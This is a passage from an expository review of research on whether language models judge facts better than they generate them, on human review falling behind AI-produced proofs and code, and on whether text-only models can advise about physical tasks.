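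D'Souza and colleagues identified another possible cause by building a small neural network with linked parts for sounds and pictures. They trained it on 20 invented words and objects, each in eight versions, and made the pictures vary five times as much as the sounds. The network learned to get from words to objects before it learned the reverse, even though it didn't have to control a mouth and had the same 20 categories to choose from in both directions.

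D'Souza and colleagues chose these variations to resemble real life, where "dog" sounds much the same each time but dogs look very different. When the network hears the word, it has to recognize a familiar sound, and any dog is a correct answer. To name a dog, it has to recognize an animal that may look unlike most other dogs. They selected the amounts of variation partly because they reliably produced a gap between comprehension and production, so the network shows that variation can cause the gap, but not that it does so in children. A text-only model may face a similar imbalance when a disease has one name but patients describe it in hundreds of ways.

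Infants understand more words than they produce partly because they are still learning to control their mouths. But D'Souza and colleagues point out that adults also understand more words than they produce, long after they have learned to speak. A text model only has to select a token, so difficulty controlling the mouth can't explain a similar gap in a model.

Practice may be the most important difference. Speakers have to find words, put them in order and add the right endings within a second or two, and people get much less practice at this than at listening. A language model doesn't have this imbalance, because it does the same calculation in pretraining as in writing. It has to predict the verb endings in every Spanish sentence it is trained on, whereas a learner can watch Spanish films for a year without having to choose one.

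## Do language models judge better than they generate?

A language model can learn to confirm a fact before it can state it, despite constant practice at producing text. Davidson and colleagues showed this by training models on facts they had made up, which earlier training text could not have contained.

One of these facts was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The 150 facts covered subjects such as politics, medicine and religion, and each was stated in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers trained eight open models on the sentences, a small one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. After every pass through the sentences, they asked each model to name the cure, and separately asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure. The training text contained no questions,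 so it gave the models no practice at either task.

All eight models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. At one stage, a model could confirm facts well above chance but state almost none of them. The gap between confirming and stating usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so it did not reveal the gap.

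The wrong candidates in this test may have been easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues describe questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. They used real diseases because there is no established answer to whether one invented drug cures another invented disease. But a model that had only learned to associate the two invented names could accept the right pairing and reject malaria. If the test had offered a second invented drug from the same training set, verification might have developed later.

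Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the original sentences.

Changing a fact had a different effect. The researchers rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer, then continued training. The models gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Ordinary text has the same limitation, since an article about a company's new director may not mention that the previous one has left.

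If the wrong candidate is the old answer, the usual gap reverses, and the model generates better than it judges. A model that always states the new answer generates perfectly, but if it accepts both answers every time, only half its judgments are right, which is no better than guessing.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same confusion in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song ranking. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence that old answers persist, because a song from a neighbouring week is also a more plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with songs from later weeks as from earlier ones, which looks more like confusion between weeks than a failure to discard old answers.

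### How much of the gap is guessing?

Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows how often a fact appears in the models' training text. Davidson and colleagues therefore chose facts that people write about to different extents: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They assumed that the web has more text about share prices than lottery draws, and more about recent events than older ones.

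The results fit three levels of coverage. With very little text about a fact, a model can neither generate nor verify it. With more, it can verify the fact but not generate it, and with enough it can do both. Share prices reached the third level for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers didn't reach it for any year.

The size of the gap at the middle level depends heavily on how we correct for guessing. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. When asked for the score of a game from that period, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If its judgments of the two claims are independent, it will accept Alice's score and reject Bob's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), and accept Bob's and reject Alice's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise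 it will accept both or reject both, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

With equal numbers of true and false scores, GPT 5.4's verdicts are right 84% of the time. Random guessing would get half the verdicts right but would almost never produce the correct score of a basketball game. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting 0.50 from the model's verification accuracy, which leaves 0.34. On that measure, the model generates better than it verifies.

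Subtraction is a good way to find out whether a judge is worth consulting. It is a poor way to compare judging with generating, because a perfect judge gets only 0.50 after the subtraction while a perfect generator gets 1. To put both on the same scale, suppose that the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. If guessing alone would earn a score of c, the model's score is s = k + (1 − k)c, so

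k = (s − c) / (1 − c).

For the basketball verdicts, this gives (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. A guess is almost never right when the task is to produce the score, so the generating score stays at 0.50.

| How we score verification | Verification | Generation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.84 | 0.50 | +0.34 |
| Chance score subtracted | 0.34 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | +0.18 |

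The same answers from the same model therefore give a large, reversed or moderate gap. The rescaled gap of 0.18 is the fairest of the three for this comparison. Its margin of error is about 0.10 if the errors in the separate scores are independent, so the gap is probably real.

Even the rescaled figure doesn't mean that GPT 5.4 had learned 68% of the scores. The formula assumes that a model either has learned an answer or guesses blindly, but a model may have learned only part of an answer. Davidson and colleagues made the false scores by changing the points by 1 to 10. Suppose a model could narrow each team's total to a range of five that included the right one, and each false score changed one team's total. The model would accept every true score and reject 80% of the false ones, so its accuracy would be 90%, or 0.80 after rescaling. If asked for the exact score, it would be right only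 one time in 25. As with the woman who knew only the season of Kalai's birthday, much of the gap between judging and generating would come from how far the false candidates were from the truth.

GPT 5.4's verdicts are also less useful when few of the scores that users propose are false. If nine out of ten are true, its verdicts would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 90% for accepting every score, and 67% of the scores it rejected would be true. Its verdicts are right more often than both always accepting and always rejecting only if between about 19% and 87% of the proposed scores are false.

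The correction makes an even bigger difference to the averages over all years and all three kinds of fact. In the table below, the generating and raw verifying scores come from Davidson and colleagues, and the formula above gives the rescaled verifying scores.

| Model | Generating | Verifying, raw | Verifying, rescaled | Raw gap | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.46 | +0.28 | +0.01 |
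| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.34 | +0.31 | −0.02 |

After rescaling, the gap between verifying and generating scores almost disappears. Davidson and colleagues conclude from the raw figures that the gap is wider in smaller models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. Part of that widening arises because a model that knows less can score as low as zero at generating, but will still score about 0.50 at verifying if it guesses. GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest model in the study, has the largest raw gap even though its verifying score of 0.39 is worse than chance. It generated no correct answers, often because it declined to answer.

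These averages don't rule out a gap at the middle level of coverage, because they also include facts that the models hardly know and facts they know well. The gap remains for the 2013 basketball games, which belong to the middle level. The training experiments are better evidence, since a model that verifies facts well above chance but can state almost none of them has a gap under either correction. But across all facts, a model can have a negligible gap.

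When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, the models' scores for stating these facts hardly changed. In judging, GPT 5.4 mini accepted more true statements (91% instead of 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43% instead of 54%). In the word-listing experiment described earlier, by contrast, reasoning almost closed GPT-5.1's gap. A model can search for words with a double letter and check their spelling, but it can't work out the winning numbers of an old lottery draw.

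Some verdicts were based on guesses about the person setting the test, not on memory. One model accepted a set of lottery numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. In another answer, a model judged that the numbers were probably made up because they were so specific.

A second model is also a weaker check than it seems, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17% of the time, more than twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

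### Checking one's own answers

In all these tests the researchers supplied the candidates. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, instead define the gap by how much a model improves when it filters its own answers. This is the method of sampling and selecting described earlier, with the model as its own judge. In symbols,

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f),

where f is the generator, g is the judge, and J(f) is the average score of the generator's answers. The judge gives each answer a score u_g, and the function w turns that score into a weight. In most of their experiments the weight is 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so weighting simply means throwing answers away. The gap is the accuracy of the answers that remain minus the accuracy of them all.

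Suppose a model gets a question right in 40 of 100 tries. As a judge, it accepts 30 of the 40 right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 60% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Accepting answers at random would give a gap of about zero, so this measure already allows for guessing.

Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest possible improvement. Here the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so its relative gap is one third. This makes comparisons between weak and strong generators fairer, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

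They tested models that had only been pretrained. On two sets of mathematics problems, each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method of judging, although they got some of the problems right. One exception was Qwen-2 0.5B, which gained 3.4 points in one comparison of methods when its score for each answer was the probability it gave to the word "Correct". Qwen-2 72B gained only 2.4 points with that method.

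Larger models did better when they wrote out a justification and then scored the answer from 1 to 10. With this method, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not.

Song and colleagues also had some models judge other models' answers. For a given generator, the gap was larger when the judge was stronger, but for a given judge it shrank as the generator got stronger, because the generator's mistakes became harder to detect. This suggests that a fixed supervisor may not be able to keep checking better and better systems, though the experiment covered only two families of models.

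A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but most of the models that Song and colleagues tested on four-by-four puzzles gained nothing from checking and filtering their own answers. Qwen-2 72B was an exception, as filtering raised the share of puzzles it solved from 9% to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2% and did not improve. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in twelve groups of four, but a model must still have learned to do this reliably. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen people check mathematics in their training text, but not sudoku.

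The benefits of self-checking also faded quickly. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to answer a question correctly within a few tries but less likely to do so within many. They had apparently stopped producing some rare correct answers because they failed to recognise them as correct.

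Song and colleagues found almost no gap between judging and generating on Natural Questions, a collection of factual trivia questions. Qwen-2 7B answered 29% of them correctly and the 72B model 41%, but filtering did not improve any Qwen-2 model by as much as one point. Their explanation is that a model can answer such a question only if it has learned the fact, in which case checking adds nothing.

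This seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues, whose models could confirm facts they couldn't state. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coverage explains the difference. If the training text mentions the facts in Natural Questions often enough, the models will have passed the middle level and will be able to both confirm and state them.

Coverage in that form can't be the whole explanation, because a model that gets 29% of the questions right hasn't fully learned most of the answers. That explanation could still work if few facts were at the middle level. The model might know some facts well and have seen the others so rarely that it could neither state nor confirm them. Nobody has measured how many facts fall into each group.

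The two definitions alone could also produce this disagreement. Suppose a model names the wrong author for a book in all 128 of its answers, but would say yes if a user suggested the right one. Davidson and colleagues' test would count this as a gap, but Song and colleagues' test couldn't, because a filter can only choose among answers the model has produced. So the model could be good at checking other people's claims about books but unable to improve its own answers by filtering them.

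### Comparing models with people

The best-known claim that models generate better than they judge comes from a comparison with people. *The Generative AI Paradox*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference in 2024, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models at the time. Its hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as a model will understand better than the model does:

g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε,

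where g measures generation, u measures understanding and ε is a margin large enough to matter.

The selective test used 13 datasets, with tasks such as continuing a conversation, summarising a news article and answering common-sense questions. A model first wrote its own response, which crowd workers judged acceptable or not. The model then had to pick the right response from several candidates. For the human scores, the test used responses that people had already written for these datasets, and had crowd workers pick from the candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing but worse at picking, and on seven of them both models did.

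When the wrong summaries came from unrelated articles, GPT-4 always chose correctly. The researchers then made the wrong summaries harder to spot by swapping up to two names or other details in an article and asking GPT-4 to summarise the altered version. GPT-4 picked the right summary over these only 19% of the time, while people did about as well as before.

That result may partly reflect a preference for style. A person wrote the right summary and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one, so a judge that went by style could have preferred the wrong one. Crowd workers in the same study often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones, and gave reasons such as length and elegance. But the workers who were asked to pick the right summary still noticed the false details, which GPT-4 mostly missed.

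In the interrogative test, models answered questions about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends, one of them an architect, build a house after "years of saving money and sketching designs". When asked how many times the architect had sketched the house, GPT-4 said the architect had sketched it once. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The researchers assumed, but didn't test, that people would do at least as well with their own stories.

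They ran similar tests with images, but one system made the images and different ones judged them, so the results can't show whether a single model generates better than it judges. The image generator also had an advantage, because it made four images for each request and the researchers counted a success if the best one matched the request.

The usual gap returned when the requests were strict, and GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text met the conditions than at meeting them. One task asked for a ten-word sentence whose third word was "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". Such a request rules out nearly all possible outputs, while an open request for a story accepts a huge range of them. The direction of the gap therefore changed within a single model as the requests became more demanding.

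Even on open requests, a model can judge worse than people and still judge better than it writes. Suppose people write an acceptable response 70% of the time and choose correctly between two candidates 98% of the time, while a model scores 80% and 92%. These scores fit the paradox, but correcting for guessing lowers the model's judging score only to 0.84, still above its writing score of 0.80.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison between people and models using models from 2025 or 2026. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) doesn't repeat the experiment, but it cites the paradox in support of FLIP, a method that uses small models' ability to generate to make them better judges. GPT-4's scores on these tasks therefore show what models could do in 2023, and may not reflect what current models can do.

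### When output outruns checking

In some fields, models now produce work faster than people can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it hasn't released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. An average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Experts can take months or years to review a major proof.

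Checking soon led to changes in the collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Some revisions repaired proofs, and others clarified the conditions under which a result holds.

A computer can check a proof in seconds or minutes if someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean, which spells out every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version so far. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten proofs in a smaller OpenAI release in August had one. But translating a proof into Lean takes work, and a developer of translation software told Scientific American that many areas of mathematics still lack the necessary building blocks. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important.

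The argument that proofs are easier to check than to find therefore applies best to formal proofs. An ordinary manuscript leaves out many steps, which a reader has to supply to be sure the proof is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes an earlier set of attempts at research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Checking these proofs doesn't necessarily take more work than finding them. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, including those that led to nothing, it used about 12,000 hours of computation. If an expert needed 40 hours for each of the 372 groups, checking them all would take about 15,000 hours, which is not much more. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while only a few people in the world may be able to check a given proof.

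We also can't tell from the release how well the model judges its own work. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so we don't know what share of the model's unselected proofs are correct, or whether the model could have found the sign error if someone had asked it to look.

Software companies face a similar shortage of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

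By April 2026 the company had roughly reached its target, and it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The additional pull requests were larger than before and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted the tools, and found an increase of about 12% at first, which grew with use. They can't determine the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

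Reviewing didn't speed up to match. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more of them than people were. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

This bottleneck would appear even if reviewing code were much easier than writing it. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and one hour to review, so reviewing is a ninth of the work. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, reviewing becomes two thirds of the work, even though each review is no harder than before.

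The quality of the software didn't visibly suffer. Developers undid changes about as often as before and made about as many fixes to changes they had already accepted. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or perhaps many earlier human reviews had caught little. But these figures include only the faults that someone noticed, and people were looking less closely.

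## Can text teach what a body would learn?

A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but advice about physical things is valid only if it works when someone follows it. People learn what works by seeing, touching and tasting, while a model trained only on text must rely on their written accounts.

Someone might need a body to give good advice about a physical domain, to know what its sensations are like, or to act in it. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a person blind from birth who wants to match a shirt to trousers. She may know that red is closer to orange than to green, and could use that to advise a friend, but she doesn't know what red looks like and can't pick out the red shirt. This section is only about whether a system without a body can give good advice.

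### Why a writer might need a body

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that nothing can learn meaning from text alone. They separate form, the sounds or marks of a language, from meaning, which they define as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things people intend to communicate with them. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it, and intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model trained on text sees only the expressions, so it has no way to learn which intentions go with them.

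In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can handle small talk. But when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send the kind of praise that followed similar messages. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help at all. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

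Today's chatbots can give usable answers to such questions, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, which applies only to systems trained on form alone. Developers have adjusted these chatbots using human ratings and have trained many of them on images.

The octopus story is less convincing about advice than about meaning. The octopus has never seen a coconut, but it has also read little except small talk, and either gap could explain why it can't give good advice. If the islanders had spent years sending each other building plans and reporting which catapults collapsed, it might have learned to recommend thicker rope without ever seeing rope. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a learner that finds regularities doesn't have to memorise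 every case.

Bender and Koller make a concession about computer code that also applies to physical domains. They first argue that a model trained only on Java programs can't learn to run them, because the code doesn't include the programs' inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the output it should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, provided that its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

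Much writing about physical things pairs an action with its result, as a unit test does. An example is "I left the varnish for an hour and it was still tacky." A model can lower its loss on that sentence by giving "tacky" a high probability after "an hour and it was still", without being told that the sentence reports a test. Bender and Koller could answer that "tacky" is only another word to the model. They may be right about meaning, but someone who follows the model's advice to wait longer will still get dry varnish. They allow for something similar in translation, saying their argument could have the surprising consequence that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

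Another argument is that skilled people know things they have never written down. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, gives the example of faces, which most of us see every day but find very hard to describe. Smells are also hard to name consistently in English, but speakers of Jahai, a language of a hunter-gatherer community, name them as consistently as things they see. So part of what seems impossible to put into words may only lack words in a particular language. Other knowledge goes unwritten because it is too obvious to mention. Bender and Koller note that the way words occur in text may not match the way things occur in the world. Their example is four-legged dogs, since people have little reason to mention that a dog has four legs.

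Senses also let people correct mistakes as they work. A potter who feels the wall of a bowl getting thin can ease off before it collapses. When she writes a handbook, she can't feel her reader's bowl, so she has to foresee the problem, as a writer without senses would. Her sense of touch helped her earlier, when she was learning what goes wrong, and a model might learn some of the same things from what potters have written.

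Some psychologists hold that understanding language involves the body, so that people understand "Sam kicked the ball" partly by reactivating brain circuits they use to kick or to watch someone kick. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* reports that critics object that much of the evidence is correlational, so this activity may accompany understanding without contributing to it. Even if people need this activity to understand the sentence, a model might reach the same answer another way.

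### Why text might be enough

A person who writes that a cloth feels rough or that a note sounds flat has already done the sensing. With enough such reports, a model can learn which materials people call rough and what makes them smoother, because those patterns help it predict the next report. It can do this without feeling roughness itself, as long as people's words vary reliably with the things they touch.

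Trott argues that text should, in principle, be enough for any task with written questions and answers. If people can specify the right answers in words, then some system built from words could give them, even if only by looking them up in an enormous table. He adds that the limits of text are hard to test because researchers must write every test of a text-only model in words, so no test could include anything that words can't express.

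The argument shows only that a solution exists, and training on the text people have written may not find it. But the testing problem only partly applies to practical advice, because even though the request and the reply are both text, we can judge the reply by a physical result. We can have someone follow the instructions for the bowl and see whether it stands.

### Predicting what people perceive

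*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which GPT models rated how similar people would find pairs of colours, sounds or tastes. The models received only descriptions, such as the codes that web designers use for colours, along with three human ratings in each prompt to show the scale. The researchers averaged the model's ten ratings for each pair and calculated how closely these averages correlated with human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

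| Domain | What the pairs came from | Highest correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones, a semitone apart | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones of different loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt, sugar and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The best results come from domains where a physical scale already captures much of what people perceive. Tones that are further apart in pitch generally sound less alike, so a model could do well by comparing positions on the scale. But people also find two notes an octave apart more alike than some notes that are closer together, which this method would miss. The models' similarity ratings rose at the octave too. They may have learned this from text, since musicians have written a great deal about octaves.

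The models did worse on timbre and taste, where no simple scale measures how much an oboe sounds like a trombone or how close a salt substitute tastes to salt. The correlation of 0.54 for taste accounts for only about 29% of the variation in people's data, compared with 85% for pitch, where the correlation was 0.92. But people may also disagree more about tastes. Marjieh and colleagues could check how well people agreed only in the two domains where they had collected the data themselves, by correlating one half of the participants with the other. The two halves correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4's 0.57 for consonants is better than it looks. The low figures for taste and timbre could reflect weak models, noisy human data or both.

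Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered many more concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on the scales people had used in two large surveys. Seven scales measured properties that don't directly concern the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, and five measured how much they act on it with a given part of the body. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings were less similar to individual people's ratings than those people's ratings were to one another.

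| Type of scale | No shortfall found, all four models | No shortfall found, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

We would expect the decline from one row to the next if the bodily view were right. But GPT-4 had all six successes on the sensory and motor scales, so much of what looked like a limit of text was a limit of the weaker models. On the taste scale, GPT-4 agreed with individual people almost exactly as well as they agreed with one another, while the other three models did far worse. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's.

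The standard was fairly easy to meet, because a model that gives roughly the average answer will often agree with a person more closely than another individual does. This makes the remaining motor failures more informative. Xu and colleagues suggest that these failures may occur because people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, better descriptions would help, but we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

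These ratings are also very different from practical advice. A model that correctly rates soup as something people experience mainly by taste may still be unable to explain how to fix a bad one. In both studies, the models also only judged words or pairs that the researchers supplied.

### What do pictures add?

If senses matter, models trained on images should know more about how things look, and Xu and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM, treating the newer model in each pair as trained on images and the older one as trained only on text. The more closely a scale was related to vision, the more the newer model tended to improve on it. A scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement for the GPT pair and 26% for the Google pair. The newer models also improved on touch, perhaps because people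 can often tell from a picture how something would feel.

Marjieh and colleagues found no such advantage for colour. GPT-4 beat the average of the earlier GPT models by 0.15 on colour and by 0.16 on both pitch and taste, which pictures should hardly affect. The researchers attribute the improvement to better training on text. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because a colour code already contains the information a picture would supply, while the word "flower" doesn't.

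Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on images, because GPT-4 also differs from its predecessors in other ways. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Xu and colleagues and Marjieh and colleagues treat it as if it was, while Miriam Hauptman and colleagues, in a study of colour, used a version they describe as text-only. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

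Newer models still differ from people in what they write unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for four properties or situations that each of 293 abstract nouns brought to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and purely verbal associations. They then compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer for each word.

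In the listing task, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, although two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. When the same models rated nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly people relate a word to emotion or colour, the best reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 between people. Larger models were better at rating but not at listing.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of this knowledge but don't use it in free writing the way people do. They also found patterns of internal activity in two small Gemma models that tracked people's ratings on sensory scales, even though the models' own ratings were poor. The researchers doubt more training on text will close the gap.

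The generating task had no wrong answers, so this result may not show a gap between generating and judging, even though it looks like one. A model that associates "justice" with "law" has made no mistake, even if most people think of a courtroom or of feeling angry. The models gave about as many sensory and motor properties overall as people did, though often for different words, so missing senses aren't an obvious cause. The clear shortage was in emotions and internal states. Nobody asked the models to include more of these, so the result shows what they write by default and doesn't test what they can write on request.

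### Colour without sight

Studies of people blind from birth can also show what language teaches about the senses. Marina Bedny, who studies their knowledge of colour, describes a common intuition, dating back to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" but would miss any deeper understanding of colour (quoted in National Eye Institute, 2021).

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind and sighted people both expect two bananas to be the same colour, and explain this in similar ways. Both also expect two cars to be less alike in colour than two strawberries. According to Barratt, who summarised the study for the British Psychological Society, blind participants could make similar inferences about new kinds of object. They couldn't have learned the colours of those objects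 from anyone's description.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind and sighted people agreed substantially about animals' size, shape and skin texture. They agreed much less about colour, even though sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. Blind people seem to work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. That helps with texture, because most mammals have fur, but they can't use it to work out that a polar bear is white. So the ease of describing something isn't enough to predict whether people will learn it from language. It also matters whether they hear the description, and whether they could work out the answer without it.

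Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which benefits from being colourful, and an instruction manual, which doesn't. Individual sighted people's estimates correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group. For blind people the figure was 0.59, and GPT-4's estimates correlated with individuals in either group at about 0.50.

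Sighted participants, blind participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. When the researchers asked why, a sighted participant mentioned the fairy-tale books at home, while a blind participant said that colours catch children's attention. A model that learns from sighted people's writing will also learn to write as if it could see. GPT-4 explained its estimate for manuals by referring to "most I've seen", though according to the researchers it had never seen one.

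The researchers then looked at the difference in colours within each pair, a stricter test because the two objects have similar shapes. GPT-4's differences correlated with blind people's at 0.60 but with sighted people's at only 0.23, which could easily be chance. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 30 pairs, but they suggest that blind people and GPT-4 rely on similar information in language, and that sighted people also use what they remember seeing.

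These studies show that people who lack one sense can still reason well about what it reveals, but not that a learner could do so without any senses. Blind people touch and move things, and learn to speak with others who share their surroundings. Bender and Koller stress the importance of such shared attention, and cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. GPT-4, if it really was text-only, had none of these advantages and still did fairly well, though less well than the blind participants.

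### Where the two views disagree

Under both views, a text-only model can give good advice about things people often describe. The views differ on where it will fail and what would help.

The bodily view predicts that errors will be most common where people rarely write down what they know, such as how hard to press clay or how a screw feels just before its thread strips. Finding that pattern wouldn't settle the matter, because missing text could also cause it. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the models did worst on old lottery draws, which have nothing to do with having a body. If missing text is the whole explanation, a model that has read equally useful records of clay work and tax law should do equally well on both. The bodily view predicts that it will still do worse on clay.

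The bodily view also predicts more errors in tasks where success depends on perceiving unfinished work. Suppose a job has nine stages, and each typically makes the result 5% too thick or too thin, at random. Someone who never checks will typically end up about 15% off, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of stages when the errors are independent. Someone who checks and corrects after every stage will be only about 5% off. A writer can't make those corrections, but she can tell the reader what to look for, such as "stop when you can see light through the edge". She doesn't need to perceive the result herself, because the reader can. The bodily view predicts trouble when she doesn't know which sign to name, or when nobody has found words for it.

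The views also imply different remedies. If the problem is only missing information, a model should do much better once skilled people write down what they had left out. If learning the skill requires a body, their descriptions will help less, and the model will improve mainly when it can sense and act for itself.

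## Can a system that has never tasted food write a good recipe?

A recipe is plausible if a reader would take it for a real one, valid if following it produces the dish it describes, and good if people enjoy eating the result. A researcher can check plausibility in a minute by reading, but checking validity takes an hour of cooking, and checking quality takes a panel of tasters. Researchers therefore have much more evidence about how AI recipes read than about how they taste.

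A valid recipe needn't be good. At carnival time in parts of Germany, people fill doughnuts with mustard to trick someone who expects jam. In *Delectable Knowledge*, a philosophical study of AI recipes, Schön (2025) argues that a recipe for these doughnuts succeeds if it produces a doughnut full of mustard, even if it tastes unpleasant.

### What touch can tell a cook

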